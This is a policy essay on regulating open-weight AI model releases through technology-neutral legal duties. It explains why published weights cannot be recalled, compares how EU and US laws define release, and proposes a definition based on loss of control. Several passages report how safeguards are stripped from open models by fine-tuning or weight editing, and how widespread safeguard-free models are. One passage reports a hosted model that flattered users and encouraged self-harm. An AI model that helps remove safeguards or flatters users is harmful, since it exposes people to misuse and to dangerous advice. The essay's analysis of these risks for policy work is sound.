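# Regulating releases of open-weight AI models through technology-neutral legal duties

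## What an open-weight release is and why it cannot be undone

In an open-weight release, a developer publishes a trained AI model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, for anyone to download. Anyone with the weights and code can run the model, change it and pass it on without asking the developer, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Meta, Google, Mistral, Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI have all released models this way. Legislators can write technology-neutral duties for such developers, which specify a function or result without naming a technology. How well those duties work depends on what a developer gives up by releasing the model.

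### Weights, training and fine-tuning

A language model consists of a program and a very large set of numbers called weights. The program converts a user's text into numbers, combines them with the weights by multiplication and addition, and predicts what text should come next. Before training, the weights are random and the predictions are worthless. The developer trains the model by feeding it examples, measuring the error in each prediction, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce that error. After trillions of fragments of text, the weights contain whatever the model has learned about grammar, chemistry or programming. Running the finished model on new input, called inference, does not change the weights and takes a tiny fraction of the computation used in training.

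Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model's weights on additional data. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives its purpose as adapting a model to a specific task or making it more useful in general. Developers also use it to teach a model to decline dangerous requests. A downstream modifier (anyone who changes a released model and uses it or passes it on) can fine-tune too, and pays only for this small last step because the developer has already paid for the expensive training.

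### Hosted, open-weight and open-source models

An open-weight model is one whose weights the public can download, whatever the licence. Users of a hosted model, by contrast, send and receive text through servers that the developer or its agents run, and do not receive the weights. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that "open source" traditionally means publishing code, data and methods as well, so that others can reproduce the work, and that many supposedly open AI releases withhold most of this. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) compares sixteen notable open releases with the Open Source Initiative's definition, and none of them supplies the account of training data that the definition requires. A Swiss public consortium, however, published the weights, data and training code for a national model. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a survey of how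 widely people use open models, uses "open-weight" as the most precise term because it applies regardless of licence or documentation.

The missing data and code would let an outsider rebuild the model, but they matter little for control because the weights alone are enough to use and alter it.

The same model can move from one category to another. On 23 October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own servers and promised to release the full weights by 4 November (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). It released them on 4 November. Until then Moonshot could have switched the model off for everyone, but now it can switch off only its own service.

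### The powers that end at publication

The developer of a hosted model can keep controlling its use because every request passes through a computer that the developer or its agent runs. The developer loses that control over a downloaded copy, which others can run without sending requests through that computer.

| Power | With a hosted model | With a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Log use | The developer can record requests and look for misuse | Requests stay on the user's machine |
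| Refuse a user | The developer can check who a customer is and close an account | Whoever has the file can run it |
| Patch | One change on the server reaches every user | Each holder decides whether to take a new version |
| Withdraw | Shutting down the service ends all use | Existing copies go on working |

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models, gives much the same list in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) and describes these options as "lost permanently" on release. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) compare two OpenAI releases in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, but went back to the old version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI's open-weight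 model gpt-oss-120b is downloaded more than three million times a month. If that model had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have done nothing about the copies already downloaded.

After an open-weight release, whoever runs the model gains the power to monitor its use and cut off users. A company that runs a downloaded model for its own customers can log their requests and close their accounts, but when someone runs the model on a private machine, no provider can do either.

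All this follows from weights being files. Copies are identical and cost almost nothing to make, so deleting one doesn't affect the others. Copies are also hard to trace. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, notes that Hugging Face, the main host for open models, publishes no per-user download figures, and that third parties who re-upload a model there need not require a login, even if its developer did. (A host is a service that stores model files for download or runs models for others.) A downloaded model runs without an internet connection. Only size limits who can run a model, since the largest ones still need data-centre hardware. But a downstream modifier can compress a model by storing each weight less precisely, which makes it somewhat less accurate, and smaller models keep improving. According to an August 2025 finding on the *Open-weight models* page of Epoch AI, a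 research group that tracks AI progress, models that fit on a consumer graphics card are at most a year behind the best models.

A developer's safeguards may not survive the release of a model's weights. Filters that screen requests and answers are separate programs, so whoever runs the model can leave them out. Fine-tuning can train refusals into the weights, but further fine-tuning or direct editing of the weights can remove them. Sokhansanj cites a team that removed most of the protections from a model with 70 billion weights for less than $200. Casper and colleagues conclude that a modifier can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so protective techniques can only make removal more work. Özcan and colleagues describe research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards while fine-tuning it for something harmless. Leaving dangerous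 material out of the training data appears to last better, since the modifier then has to supply the missing knowledge, but Casper and colleagues report failures as well as successes with this approach.

### The spread of models without safeguards

Removing safeguards has become routine. The AI security company 10a Labs (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, searched Hugging Face for uploads from January 2024 to early March 2026 and found 3,471 original models whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards. Other users had repackaged each of these 2.4 times on average, mostly into compressed versions that run on ordinary computers. Output rose from about 89 originals a month to about 338 after a free tool, released in late 2025, reduced the work to a single command. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report from May, counted over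 6,000 models of one safeguard-removed type on Hugging Face, against about 600 in 2024. Careful developers fare no better. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss for extra safety testing, and hundreds of versions without safeguards have appeared since, according to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*

Sokhansanj tested 20 modified models with unsafe requests, such as requests for election disinformation or criminal instruction. The models complied with 80.0% of these requests on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models. Smaller modified models were sometimes as compliant as much larger ones.

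It is far less clear how much harm results. One model can account for several of the repositories counted, and download figures do not measure how many people use a model or what they use it for. 10a Labs also found 1,643 software projects built on models without safeguards. It classed a quarter of them as explicitly malicious; the rest could serve either legitimate or harmful ends. The damage is plain in one area. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

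### What a developer can still do

A developer who regrets a release can take the files down, publish a better version or warn users. Microsoft published VibeVoice, a research system for synthetic speech, on 25 August 2025. On 5 September it announced that it had removed the speech-generation code from its repository after finding people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". The day before, someone had uploaded a copy of the largest model to Hugging Face. *vibevoice-models*, a community mirror on the same site, lists that copy as its source for the model Microsoft had pulled and distributes the model under the original licence.

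Takedowns still have some value. Casper and colleagues accept that a model becomes much less accessible when the main services stop offering it, and a casual user may never look further. But 10a Labs found repackaged copies spread over separate accounts, formats and hosts, so action against one repository removes only one of several sources. A corrected version helps only the people who choose to install it, and someone who wants the old behaviour has no reason to do so. Warnings also depend on users choosing to act, and the developer has no list of users to send them to. Licence terms still apply after publication, but users may not comply with them. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes, which the models' licence expressly forbade.

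The developer can make the model harder to find and give people reasons to replace it, but it cannot stop any copy from running, so these steps do not amount to a recall like a car maker's.

### The case for openness

Open weights are hard to govern because the developer cannot change or withdraw copies that others hold, but this is also part of the case for them. AISI, which takes the risks seriously, counts it as a benefit that users get a dependable base that no provider can change or discontinue. A firm that builds a product on its own copy will not lose that product because a supplier retires the model or raises the price, as can happen with a hosted model. Having a copy also helps with privacy, since a hospital or a bank can run the model on its own machines and send no data to the developer. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, gives this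 as one reason enterprises want such models.

Price data support the argument that open-weight releases increase competition. On cybersecurity tasks that both models solved every time, AISI calculated a cost of $15.17 per task for Anthropic's hosted Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for the open-weight GLM-5.2, at the developers' advertised rates. Mozilla reports that eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, were open-weight in August 2026. Mozilla campaigns for openness, but it also reports that, in its survey of developers, projects with open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than projects with closed ones.

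Open weights also allow outside scrutiny. The release of DeepSeek's R1 let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the state of the art, as Casper and colleagues acknowledge, and some of AISI's own research needs access to weights. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter that Amazon, Meta, Nvidia and Hugging Face also signed, argues that closed models can fail "in ways that outsiders cannot detect" and that defenders against cyberattack need models as capable as the attackers'. The signatories have money at stake, and the letter concedes that developers cannot control weights once they are released. Its comparison with open-source software also works better for finding flaws than for fixing them, since releasing a repaired model does not fix the copies already in circulation. Still, even Anthropic, which sells closed models, has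 published support for the point about defenders. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues report bypassing the safeguards of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. They judged that the model significantly strengthens malicious actors, but they agree that it can also help defenders.

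Some defenders of openness object to the safeguards themselves. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular tool for removing them, told NPR that a very small number of companies now decides what is acceptable, and that keeping unrestricted models for the powerful "will lock in power structures forever". Someone who opposes removing safeguards can still see the problem, because the powers in the table above also apply to users who have done nothing wrong.

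### How far open models lag behind

The stakes of a release depend on what the model can do and on its marginal risk, meaning what it adds to what people can already do with existing tools. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each leading open model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using its own index, estimated in May that the gap had averaged four months since January 2026.

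Such figures may understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. Raschka adds that the closed laboratories may have reached the same scores sooner with unreleased models.

Estimates of the gap are somewhat longer for cybersecurity. AISI found in July 2026 that the leading open models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's measure. The two ranges overlap and come from different tests, so they are not evidence that the gap has widened since the summer. AISI treats the gap as time for defenders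 with access to the best closed models to fix their own systems before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes that were published but not yet delivered to users into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each.

Can a law that defines duties by function or result, without naming a technology, govern a release after which the developer can no longer observe, alter or stop the model? Where such a duty implicitly depends on the developer keeping that control, what could the law require instead before, at and after release?

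## What it means for a law to be technology-neutral

A technology-neutral law leaves the choice of technical means to those who must obey it. A limit on radio interference is neutral, because a company may use any equipment that stays under the limit. A rule requiring mobile operators to use GSM, the European mobile phone standard of the 1990s, is technology-specific. EU legislators made neutrality a principle of telecoms law in 2002 and have since applied it to data protection and cybersecurity. They favour it because technology changes faster than statutes do. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force more than three years after it was proposed, and ChatGPT was released about halfway through that period.

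### Equal treatment, durability and not steering innovation

*The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025) explains that people use the term for three ideas. The first is equal treatment, which means that technologies doing the same job face the same rules. The second is durability, which means wording a statute so that it survives technical change, since a parliament cannot amend it every six months. The third is that law should not steer innovation, so that customers rather than officials decide which technology succeeds. *Reverse Engineering Informational Privacy Law* (Birnhack, 2012) illustrates this third idea with electronic signatures. If legislators had accepted only one signing technology as valid, competitors would have had less reason to build a better one.

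These aims often support the same wording, but they can conflict. EU telecoms regulators could require a dominant operator to open its copper network to rivals. When operators began building fibre networks, equal treatment and durability both favoured applying the same duty to fibre without a new law. But established operators complained that uncertainty over these duties discouraged investment in fibre, as Maxwell and Bourreau recount in *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation* (2015). A debate followed about a "regulatory holiday" for new networks, which would have helped fibre by treating it better than copper.

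A law that places the same duties on developers of equally capable hosted and open-weight models treats them equally in its wording. But it discourages developers from publishing weights if only those who host their models can perform the duties.

In *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, Reed (2007) observed that advocates of neutrality used the word in different senses, and asked whether neutrality achieves what legislators want from it. Later writers still list different meanings. Maxwell and Bourreau, for instance, count result-based standards as one meaning but do not list durability as a separate one.

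The term's ambiguity is useful to negotiators. The European Commission described its broad definition of AI as technology-neutral, while the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued that the same breadth violated neutrality. France, Germany and Italy then cited neutrality to oppose special rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. *Technology neutrality as a way to future-proof regulation*, a 2025 study in the *European Journal of Risk Regulation*, uses Reed's work to classify these positions. Industry mostly used the term to mean room for innovation, while civil society groups mostly used it to mean a law that would keep protecting people's rights.

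### How drafters write neutral rules

A functional definition describes what something does. The EU's 2002 telecoms directive defined a communications network, in essence, as a system for conveying signals by electromagnetic means, whatever information the signals carry. Meyers and colleagues note that this definition has since covered many new technologies. The AI Act likewise defines an AI system by its ability to infer from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. This definition covers both trained models and older programs that reason from logical rules.

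Drafters can also specify a result. Engineers and economists call such a rule a performance standard, as opposed to a design standard, which prescribes the equipment. Maxwell and Bourreau think performance standards generally promote innovation and efficiency, but they point out two drawbacks. A small company may have to guess which technology will achieve the result, though drafters can help by listing examples that will pass. Regulators also have a harder time verifying compliance. Maxwell and Bourreau therefore doubt that performance standards suit cases where verification is difficult and the danger is high, such as nuclear power plants. The most capable open-weight releases may well be another, since a tester has to estimate in advance what strangers will do with the model.

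An open norm is a legal term whose content changes while the text stays the same. Providers of high-risk systems under the AI Act must take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art", so they must do more as methods improve. US patent law uses a similar device, the imaginary "person having ordinary skill in the art", whose knowledge differs between fields and grows over time. Open norms are awkward to apply to open-weight models because copies already released aren't updated automatically as the state of the art advances.

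All these methods leave someone else to fill in the details, and drafters often choose deliberately who that will be. Meyers and colleagues recommend independent regulators, who have the expertise to apply general principles and can revise their own guidance quickly. Industry standards bodies can also fill in some of the details. If nobody else does, courts must. The Dutch Supreme Court, for example, had to decide whether a provision protecting property extended to electricity. According to the Dutch law professor Ronald Leenes, the judges reasoned from the provision's purpose. Because electricity has value and people can control, transfer and accumulate it, they concluded that it deserved the same protection as other assets.

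### Koops's trade-off between durability and certainty

When drafters move detail out of a statute, readers can learn less from it about what they must do. Koops (2006), in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, treats this as the central trade-off. He argues that legislators should avoid naming technologies only to the extent that the law becomes durable enough and still gives people enough legal certainty. He says the right balance depends on several criteria, including the goal of the regulation, the nature and turbulence of the technology, how urgently people need certainty, and how much room the text leaves for interpretation.

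For open-weight releases, these criteria conflict. The technology is about as turbulent as any that legislators have faced, which favours abstract wording. But a goal of restricting releases favours more specific wording. Birnhack argues that restrictive laws should be narrow and precise where they might deter innovation or speech, and duties on publishing a model might deter both.

Legal certainty is more urgent for open-weight models than for most products, because a developer who misreads the law cannot correct the mistake by patching a model already released. Birnhack describes a division of labour in which the legislature sets a general rule in advance and judges work out its meaning case by case. Interpretation by judges helps less here, because an unfavourable judgment can bring a penalty and guide the next release but comes too late to change the one in dispute.

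Koops proposes combining general and concrete rules at several levels of law, with periodic evaluation. For open-weight releases, a statute could require developers to assess what others could do with a model, and a regulator could keep a list of acceptable tests and revise it every year. Developers would then know before publishing what they had to do, and parliament would not need to amend the statute whenever a test went out of date.

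### Ohm's case for naming the technology

Some scholars doubt that durability is a virtue. The US law professor Paul Ohm argued for technology-specific surveillance laws in *The Argument Against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws* (2010). As Birnhack summarises the argument, some technical differences deserve different treatment, and specific laws also limit the power of the executive. If the police want to use a technology that the statute does not mention, Congress has to examine the question openly and with public participation. Under a neutral statute, officials can decide for themselves that their existing powers cover the new technology.

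Experience with sunset clauses, which make a law expire on a set date, partly supports this argument. Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets the government monitor foreigners, has had such a clause since 2008. Lauenroth (2025) studied its renewal in *Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation* and concluded that the deadline ensures a robust public debate in which the executive takes a real part. But debate doesn't always produce a decision. The last renewal ran to April 2026, and Congress failed to agree that month. Foundation for American Innovation's *Time to Make a Deal* attributes this to an impasse between members who want a warrant requirement for searches of Americans' messages and an administration that wants no reforms.

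Legislators may also leave an outdated law alone. The US Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 is part of the technology-specific law that Ohm had in mind. Cooper (2026), in *Harmonizing ECPA to Close Gaps and Increase Statutory Coherence*, finds that forty years of technical change have exposed gaps and inconsistencies in the Act that weaken both privacy and the framework for police access to data, and proposes technology-neutral rules to address them.

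Ohm's argument is also weaker for release duties than for surveillance. When a surveillance power does not cover a new technology, the gap restrains the government while Congress deliberates. But developers can publish any model that a release duty does not cover, and a later statute cannot recall the published weights. A sunset clause creates the same risk if the duty lapses before legislators agree on a replacement. A compulsory review that leaves the duty in force would avoid that risk and keep much of the benefit Ohm wants.

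Other critics look for a middle course. Greenberg, in *Rethinking Technology Neutrality*, examined US copyright law, which legislators have built on neutral default rules for four decades. They have had to revise it repeatedly, and it has still applied inconsistently to equivalent technologies. Greenberg would write laws for known technologies, keep them neutral within each domain, and let courts and agencies decide whether those laws extend to new technologies. A reply, *Improving Technology Neutrality Through Compulsory Licensing*, accepts much of this but attributes some of the failures to judges who did not follow the neutral approach. Mireille Hildebrandt (2013) and a co-author argue that neutral law sometimes needs technology-specific law to compensate, because technology is never neutral in its effects.

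### Almada's account of neutrality as delegation

Almada (2024), in *Delegating the law of artificial intelligence*, offers a way to reconcile the competing definitions by treating technology-neutral regulation as the delegation of power to decide what the law on a technology contains. For example, a legislature that requires "appropriate" safeguards leaves someone else to decide which safeguards those are. Almada's later paper, *Technology neutrality in European Union digital regulation*, sets out three questions about any technology-neutral law: who exercises the delegated power, which safeguards apply to them, and whether the arrangement serves the regulators' aims.

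In practice, who decides what a law's general terms mean matters more than whether the statute names particular technologies. Two laws that both require "reasonable precautions" may work quite differently if one lets a regulator define the phrase and the other leaves it to companies. The AI Act gives much of the power over high-risk systems to CEN and CENELEC, private European standards organisations in which industry has strong influence. The *European Journal of Risk Regulation* study warns that the technical language of their standards may obscure value judgements about safety and rights, with little public oversight.

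If a law on open-weight releases gives no regulator or independent tester a role before publication, the developer alone decides what counts as a reasonable precaution at the only point when the weights can still be kept private. For that release, the legislature has delegated the decision to the company, even if it meant to delegate it to an expert agency.

### What nine AI Act documents show about durability

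The same study examined whether neutrality had made the AI Act more durable. It analysed nine policy documents that mention neutrality or future-proofing, including the final Act, and looked at how the Act defines AI and handles risk, and how authorities enforce it.

The Commission's 2021 proposal regulated AI by intended use, such as hiring or medical care. This looked technology-neutral because the rules did not depend on how a system worked. But a large language model has no single intended use. After ChatGPT's release, legislators added separate duties for providers of general-purpose models, with stricter ones above a threshold of training computation. The study agrees with opponents that these duties singled out one type of technology, but concludes that they made the Act more durable, because it would otherwise have been severely out of date.

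The study found neutral wording less effective for risk. Providers of high-risk systems must deal with "reasonably foreseeable" risks, which the study considers too reactive for models that can have abilities their makers didn't expect. The study is more favourable on enforcement. The Commission can amend parts of the Act without a new legislative process, which helps the law keep up with technology but reduces parliamentary control.

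These findings rest on one researcher's reading of a small set of texts, and the Act had been in force for only about a year when the study appeared. According to the study, the Act's durability is only potential until authorities enforce it. The special rules can also be read as repairing a draft that had never been fully neutral. Birnhack argues that laws with neutral wording usually contain hidden assumptions about a particular technology, which become visible only when a new one arrives. The 2021 proposal fits that description well, since its drafters pictured AI as a product with a purpose.

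Meyers and colleagues are more critical of the same rules. They accept that a technology-specific criterion can be a reasonable proxy for risk, but doubt that training computation will remain one for long. Their criticism is compatible with the study's praise, because bringing general-purpose models into the law widened its scope even if the computation threshold used to classify them stops tracking risk.

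### Value-chain neutrality and the Skype case

A law can contain hidden assumptions about companies as well as machines. The same office software can run on a customer's own computer or on a supplier's servers, and the choice changes who installs updates and who holds the data. This division of work among developers, distributors and users is called a value chain. Meyers and colleagues argue that drafters who assume one particular value chain can favour one technology without naming it. As a remedy, they propose value-chain neutrality, which means that law should not assume a particular division of roles.

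One example comes from the 2002 telecoms directive. It defined a communications service as one normally provided for pay and consisting "wholly or mainly in the conveyance of signals" on communications networks. This sounds neutral, and it fitted traditional telephone companies, which both sold calls and carried them. But Skype's users got their internet connection from another company, and Skype supplied the software that let them talk over it.

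Meyers and colleagues write that such services fell outside the definition, but the courts excluded only some of them. In 2011 the Belgian telecoms regulator, IBPT, asked Skype to register SkypeOut, a paid feature for calling ordinary phone numbers. Skype answered that it transmitted no signals itself. IBPT fined it €223,454 in 2016, and Skype went to court. In *Skype v IBPT* (2019), the Court of Justice of the EU held that SkypeOut was a communications service even though other companies owned the wires, because Skype took payment, made the agreements with phone companies that allowed calls to go through, and was responsible to its customers for the result. A disclaimer in its terms of service made no difference. But the Court accepted that free calls between two Skype users did not count. Eight days later it ruled that Gmail did not count either, as *EU Court Clarifies the Application of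 the EU Legal Framework* (2019) reports.

Besides registration, the classification brought duties on data protection, security, access to emergency services and access to an ombudsman, according to Eubelius' *SkypeOut is subject to the Electronic Communications Act* (2019). A voice call could therefore be subject to these duties if it ended at a phone number but not if it ended in an app. According to Meyers and colleagues, this difference may have given challengers to the old telephone companies more freedom, but it distorted competition between services that often did the same job. The EU removed the distinction in its 2018 Electronic Communications Code, by which time traditional telephony was already in decline. According to Mondaq's *Clarity Given By EU Court Of Justice On Its Interpretation*, both Skype and Gmail were likely to come under the Code's new category of "interpersonal communications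 services".

The judges could apply the old wording to SkypeOut because they found that a company had customers and had made agreements on their behalf. Open-weight models may have no such company behind them, for instance when someone runs a stranger's modified copy at home. A court looking for whoever is responsible to the user for the service may then find only the user.

Proponents of value-chain neutrality acknowledge that it has limits. Meyers and colleagues think it can be useful to make one actor primarily responsible before a product reaches the market, so that companies do not duplicate work. They object mainly to rigid roles afterwards, when unexpected harms appear and several parties each hold part of the information needed to address them. Companies have an interest in rules that spread responsibility along the chain, and the paper had support or input from Amazon and Microsoft.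 It also had support or input from IBPT, the regulator that had fined Microsoft's subsidiary Skype.

### Rewriting a rule about video tapes

A US privacy statute shows what changes when a drafter replaces the name of a technology with a function. The Video Privacy Protection Act of 1988 restricts what a "video tape service provider" may disclose about its customers. In simplified form, the rule is:

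> A business that rents or sells video tapes may not disclose which tapes a customer chose.

The real statute adds "similar audio visual material" to its definition. In 2012 a federal court relied on those words, Birnhack reports, to hold that the Act extended to online video. A functional version would have made the point without a lawsuit:

> Anyone who supplies video to the public, by any means, may not disclose what an identifiable person watched.

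This rule covers tapes, discs, streaming and any later format. A rental shop and a streaming site have the same duty, and a business cannot escape it by changing formats. The drawback is that businesses may be less certain whether the rule applies to them. A shopkeeper in 1988 knew whether the shop rented tapes, but a newspaper that puts clips on its website may not know whether it "supplies video to the public", and may have to ask a lawyer or wait for a court to decide. Ohm objects that the legislature also loses an occasion to reconsider the rule when the technology changes. A streaming company can record every pause and repeat, and Congress might have wanted stricter rules for it than for a shop with a list of rentals.

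The new wording also preserves an assumption from the video shop, namely that whoever supplies the video knows who watches it. Suppose someone posts a film for download and others pass copies around. The person who posted it has no viewing records to keep secret, while the maker of a smart television may have plenty and yet supply no video. Another draft could attach the duty to the records:

> Anyone who holds a record of what an identifiable person watched may not disclose it.

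This functional wording works however the industry divides its roles, because the duty falls on whoever can break it. But it also binds schools, hotels and families who share an account. Legislators would have to write exceptions for them, and each one would bring back some of the detail that the wording had removed.

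## Defining release by loss of control

A law on releases has to define the act that triggers its duties, and the wording of that definition can decide who must comply. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a US developer releases an advanced model. If "releases" includes opening a hosted service, a developer would need approval even for a model it could switch off the next day. A definition limited to models under an open-source licence would let a developer avoid the duty by changing the licence.

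### "Placing on the market" and "deploying"

The AI Act ties its duties for general-purpose models to "placing on the market", which the European Commission's *Article 3* page defines as the first making available of a model on the EU market. "Making available" means supplying the model for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, lists software libraries, direct downloads, physical copies and APIs as examples. (An API, or application programming interface, lets a customer's software send requests to a hosted model.) The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add cloud services, chatbots, mobile apps and copies installed on a customer's own machines.

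This wording favours no method of distribution, so it suits duties that every provider can perform, such as writing documentation. But it treats a hosted service and a public download as the same kind of event, and because of the word "first", it can miss the moment when the developer loses control. Suppose a developer offers a hosted model to EU customers in October and publishes the weights in November, much as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The developer placed the model on the market in October, and publishing the weights does not count as placing it there again. For models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most advanced ones, the European Commission's guidelines do mention more thorough risk assessment "before key decisions in the lifecycle of the model". Publishing the weights is plausibly such a decision, but the guidelines do not name it, and they do not bind providers.

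US drafters prefer the verb "deploy". Under California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, a developer deploys such a model when it lets a third party use, change or copy it, or combine it with other software, according to the text on the legal database Counsel Stack. Allowing use alone is enough, so a hosted service counts. The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, has nearly the same definition. In *Defining Technologies of our Time*, Cavello, Garcia and colleagues (2026) found a lot of such copying in AI legislation and warn that drafters can rarely see what assumptions a borrowed definition carries.

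The FRONTIER Act treats a later publication of weights as a new event. A significant change in how a developer deploys a model is a "substantial modification" if it makes a new risk assessment necessary. The bill gives "releasing a model weight" and adding a feature as examples. It leaves the detailed criteria to an Under Secretary of Commerce, who would therefore decide whether publishing weights gets more scrutiny than an ordinary product update.

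The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, comes closest to a control test. It defines "deploy" as releasing, selling or otherwise providing access to an advanced system "outside the custody of the developer", including by an open-source release. Custody is the right idea, but the phrase could describe either the system, which would exclude hosted models because they never leave the developer's servers, or the access, which would cover a hosted service with even one outside customer. A developer that misreads the definition could be fined at least $1 million a day.

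### Licence tests and file tests

The AI Act uses the phrase "free and open-source licence" for a narrower purpose, to exempt some providers from documentation duties. Such a licence must let people access, use, modify and redistribute the model. According to the European Commission, a licence does not qualify if it limits users to research, forbids redistribution, or requires companies with more than a certain number of users to seek separate permission. These conditions are reasonable for deciding which developers deserve an exemption for openness, but they don't show whether a developer still controls the model. Anyone can download a model published under a research-only licence, and the developer has no more power over those copies than over copies under a permissive licence. If release duties depended on the licence, a developer could avoid them by adding one restrictive clause, even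 though the same people could download the same files.

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecoms and internet policy, instead used the phrase "widely available model weights" in its report on open models. This phrase applies regardless of licence, which is an improvement, and it excludes hosted models. NTIA's *Recommendations* describe, as one possible future measure, restricting the open sharing of weights while still letting the public use hosted models. But "widely" has no clear limit, and a test based on weights depends on the type of file, not on how much control the developer still has. Such a test arguably includes encrypted weights on millions of phones that the maker can still disable, and it may exclude a small file of changes that makes a public model more dangerous.

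Listing distribution methods causes a similar problem. A draft statute by the US policy analyst Dean W. Ball distinguishes open-weights release, open-source release, hosted inference and on-device distribution. The on-device category includes both products that the maker can disable remotely and products that it cannot.

The table applies the main wordings to three simple cases.

| Wording | Hosted service only | Public download under a research-only licence | Weight files sold to ten companies |
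|---|---|---|---|
| "Placing on the market" (AI Act) | Covered | Covered, if part of a commercial activity | Covered |
| "Free and open-source licence" (AI Act) | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| "Widely available model weights" (NTIA) | Not covered | Covered | Probably not covered |
| "Deploy" (SB 53 and FRONTIER Act) | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| "Deploy" (Hawley–Blumenthal bill) | Unclear | Covered | Covered |

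Every wording that covers the sale to ten companies also covers, or may cover, hosted services. None of them distinguishes cases by whether the developer can still intervene.

### A definition in three parts

A duty meant for releases that nobody can undo can refer to that property directly:

> A release is irrevocable if it makes a model available to persons outside the releaser's control and the releaser can no longer prevent, alter or end the model's use.

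"Making available" requires the releaser to act, but it does not require a particular licence, file format or price. Unlike the AI Act, the definition also does not require a commercial activity, because a copy published by a hobbyist lasts as long as one published by a company.

The phrase "persons outside the releaser's control" excludes employees, and also contractors who work only on the releaser's machines. SB 53 instead considers the purpose of giving outside testers access, so a developer does not "deploy" a model by giving it to someone mainly for development or evaluation. Control is a safer criterion than purpose because a tester who takes the files away can later use them for anything, while one who works on the developer's servers cannot keep the model.

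The last part needs the most care, because on a loose reading a developer could escape the definition by keeping some trivial power, such as choosing who may download the files or offering updates that users can ignore. The test should therefore be what the releaser can do about copies other people already have, without needing their cooperation. A manufacturer that can force an update onto a device still has control under this test, since the update could disable the model.

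Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, puts the boundary between open and closed models at the point where weights become publicly available. Zhang admits that this division is "reductive", because access ranges from closed services through gated releases to unrestricted downloads. A test based on loss of control classifies some of the intermediate cases differently than Zhang's boundary does.

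### Download behind an identity check

The definition covers releases in which a developer gives weights only to people who prove their identity, because the developer cannot change or delete the files that an approved user has downloaded, and that user can upload them elsewhere without any check. European Commission guidance also treats such a release as open, allowing identity checks under a free and open-source licence as long as they do not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin.

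The law should cover these releases too, since otherwise developers could avoid it by adding a login page. A regulator could still count the check as a precaution, because it leaves a record of the first recipients.

### Weights given to ten customers

Suppose a developer sells its model's weights to ten banks, which run the model in their own data centres. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered this sale. According to LegiPlex's summary, the bill would have restricted making risky models available for "commercial or public, or foreseeably public, use". A sale to banks is commercial even if the public never uses the model.

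Under the functional definition, whether the developer has kept control depends on the terms of supply. It keeps control if it supplies locked machines that it can shut down remotely, but not if it hands over ordinary files without conditions. A harder case is a contract in which each bank promises not to pass the files on and to delete them when asked. The developer knows all ten holders and can sue them, which it cannot do with the unknown users of a public download. But a judgment against a bank does not retrieve copies that an employee has already given to strangers. A contract should count as control only if the developer can verify that the banks comply, for instance through audits.

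The law should cover the unconditional sale, but with lighter duties than for a public download, because ten known banks are much less likely than the whole internet to include someone planning an attack. Meeting the definition means only that the developer cannot correct a mistake, so legislators can still vary the duties by who receives the model.

### Encrypted weights on a device

A phone maker can encrypt a model's stored weights and have a protected part of the phone decrypt them while the model runs. The owner can then use the model but cannot read or copy the weights. If the maker can also force updates or withdraw the decryption key, the definition rightly does not cover the phone, because the maker can repair a fault much as it could on a server.

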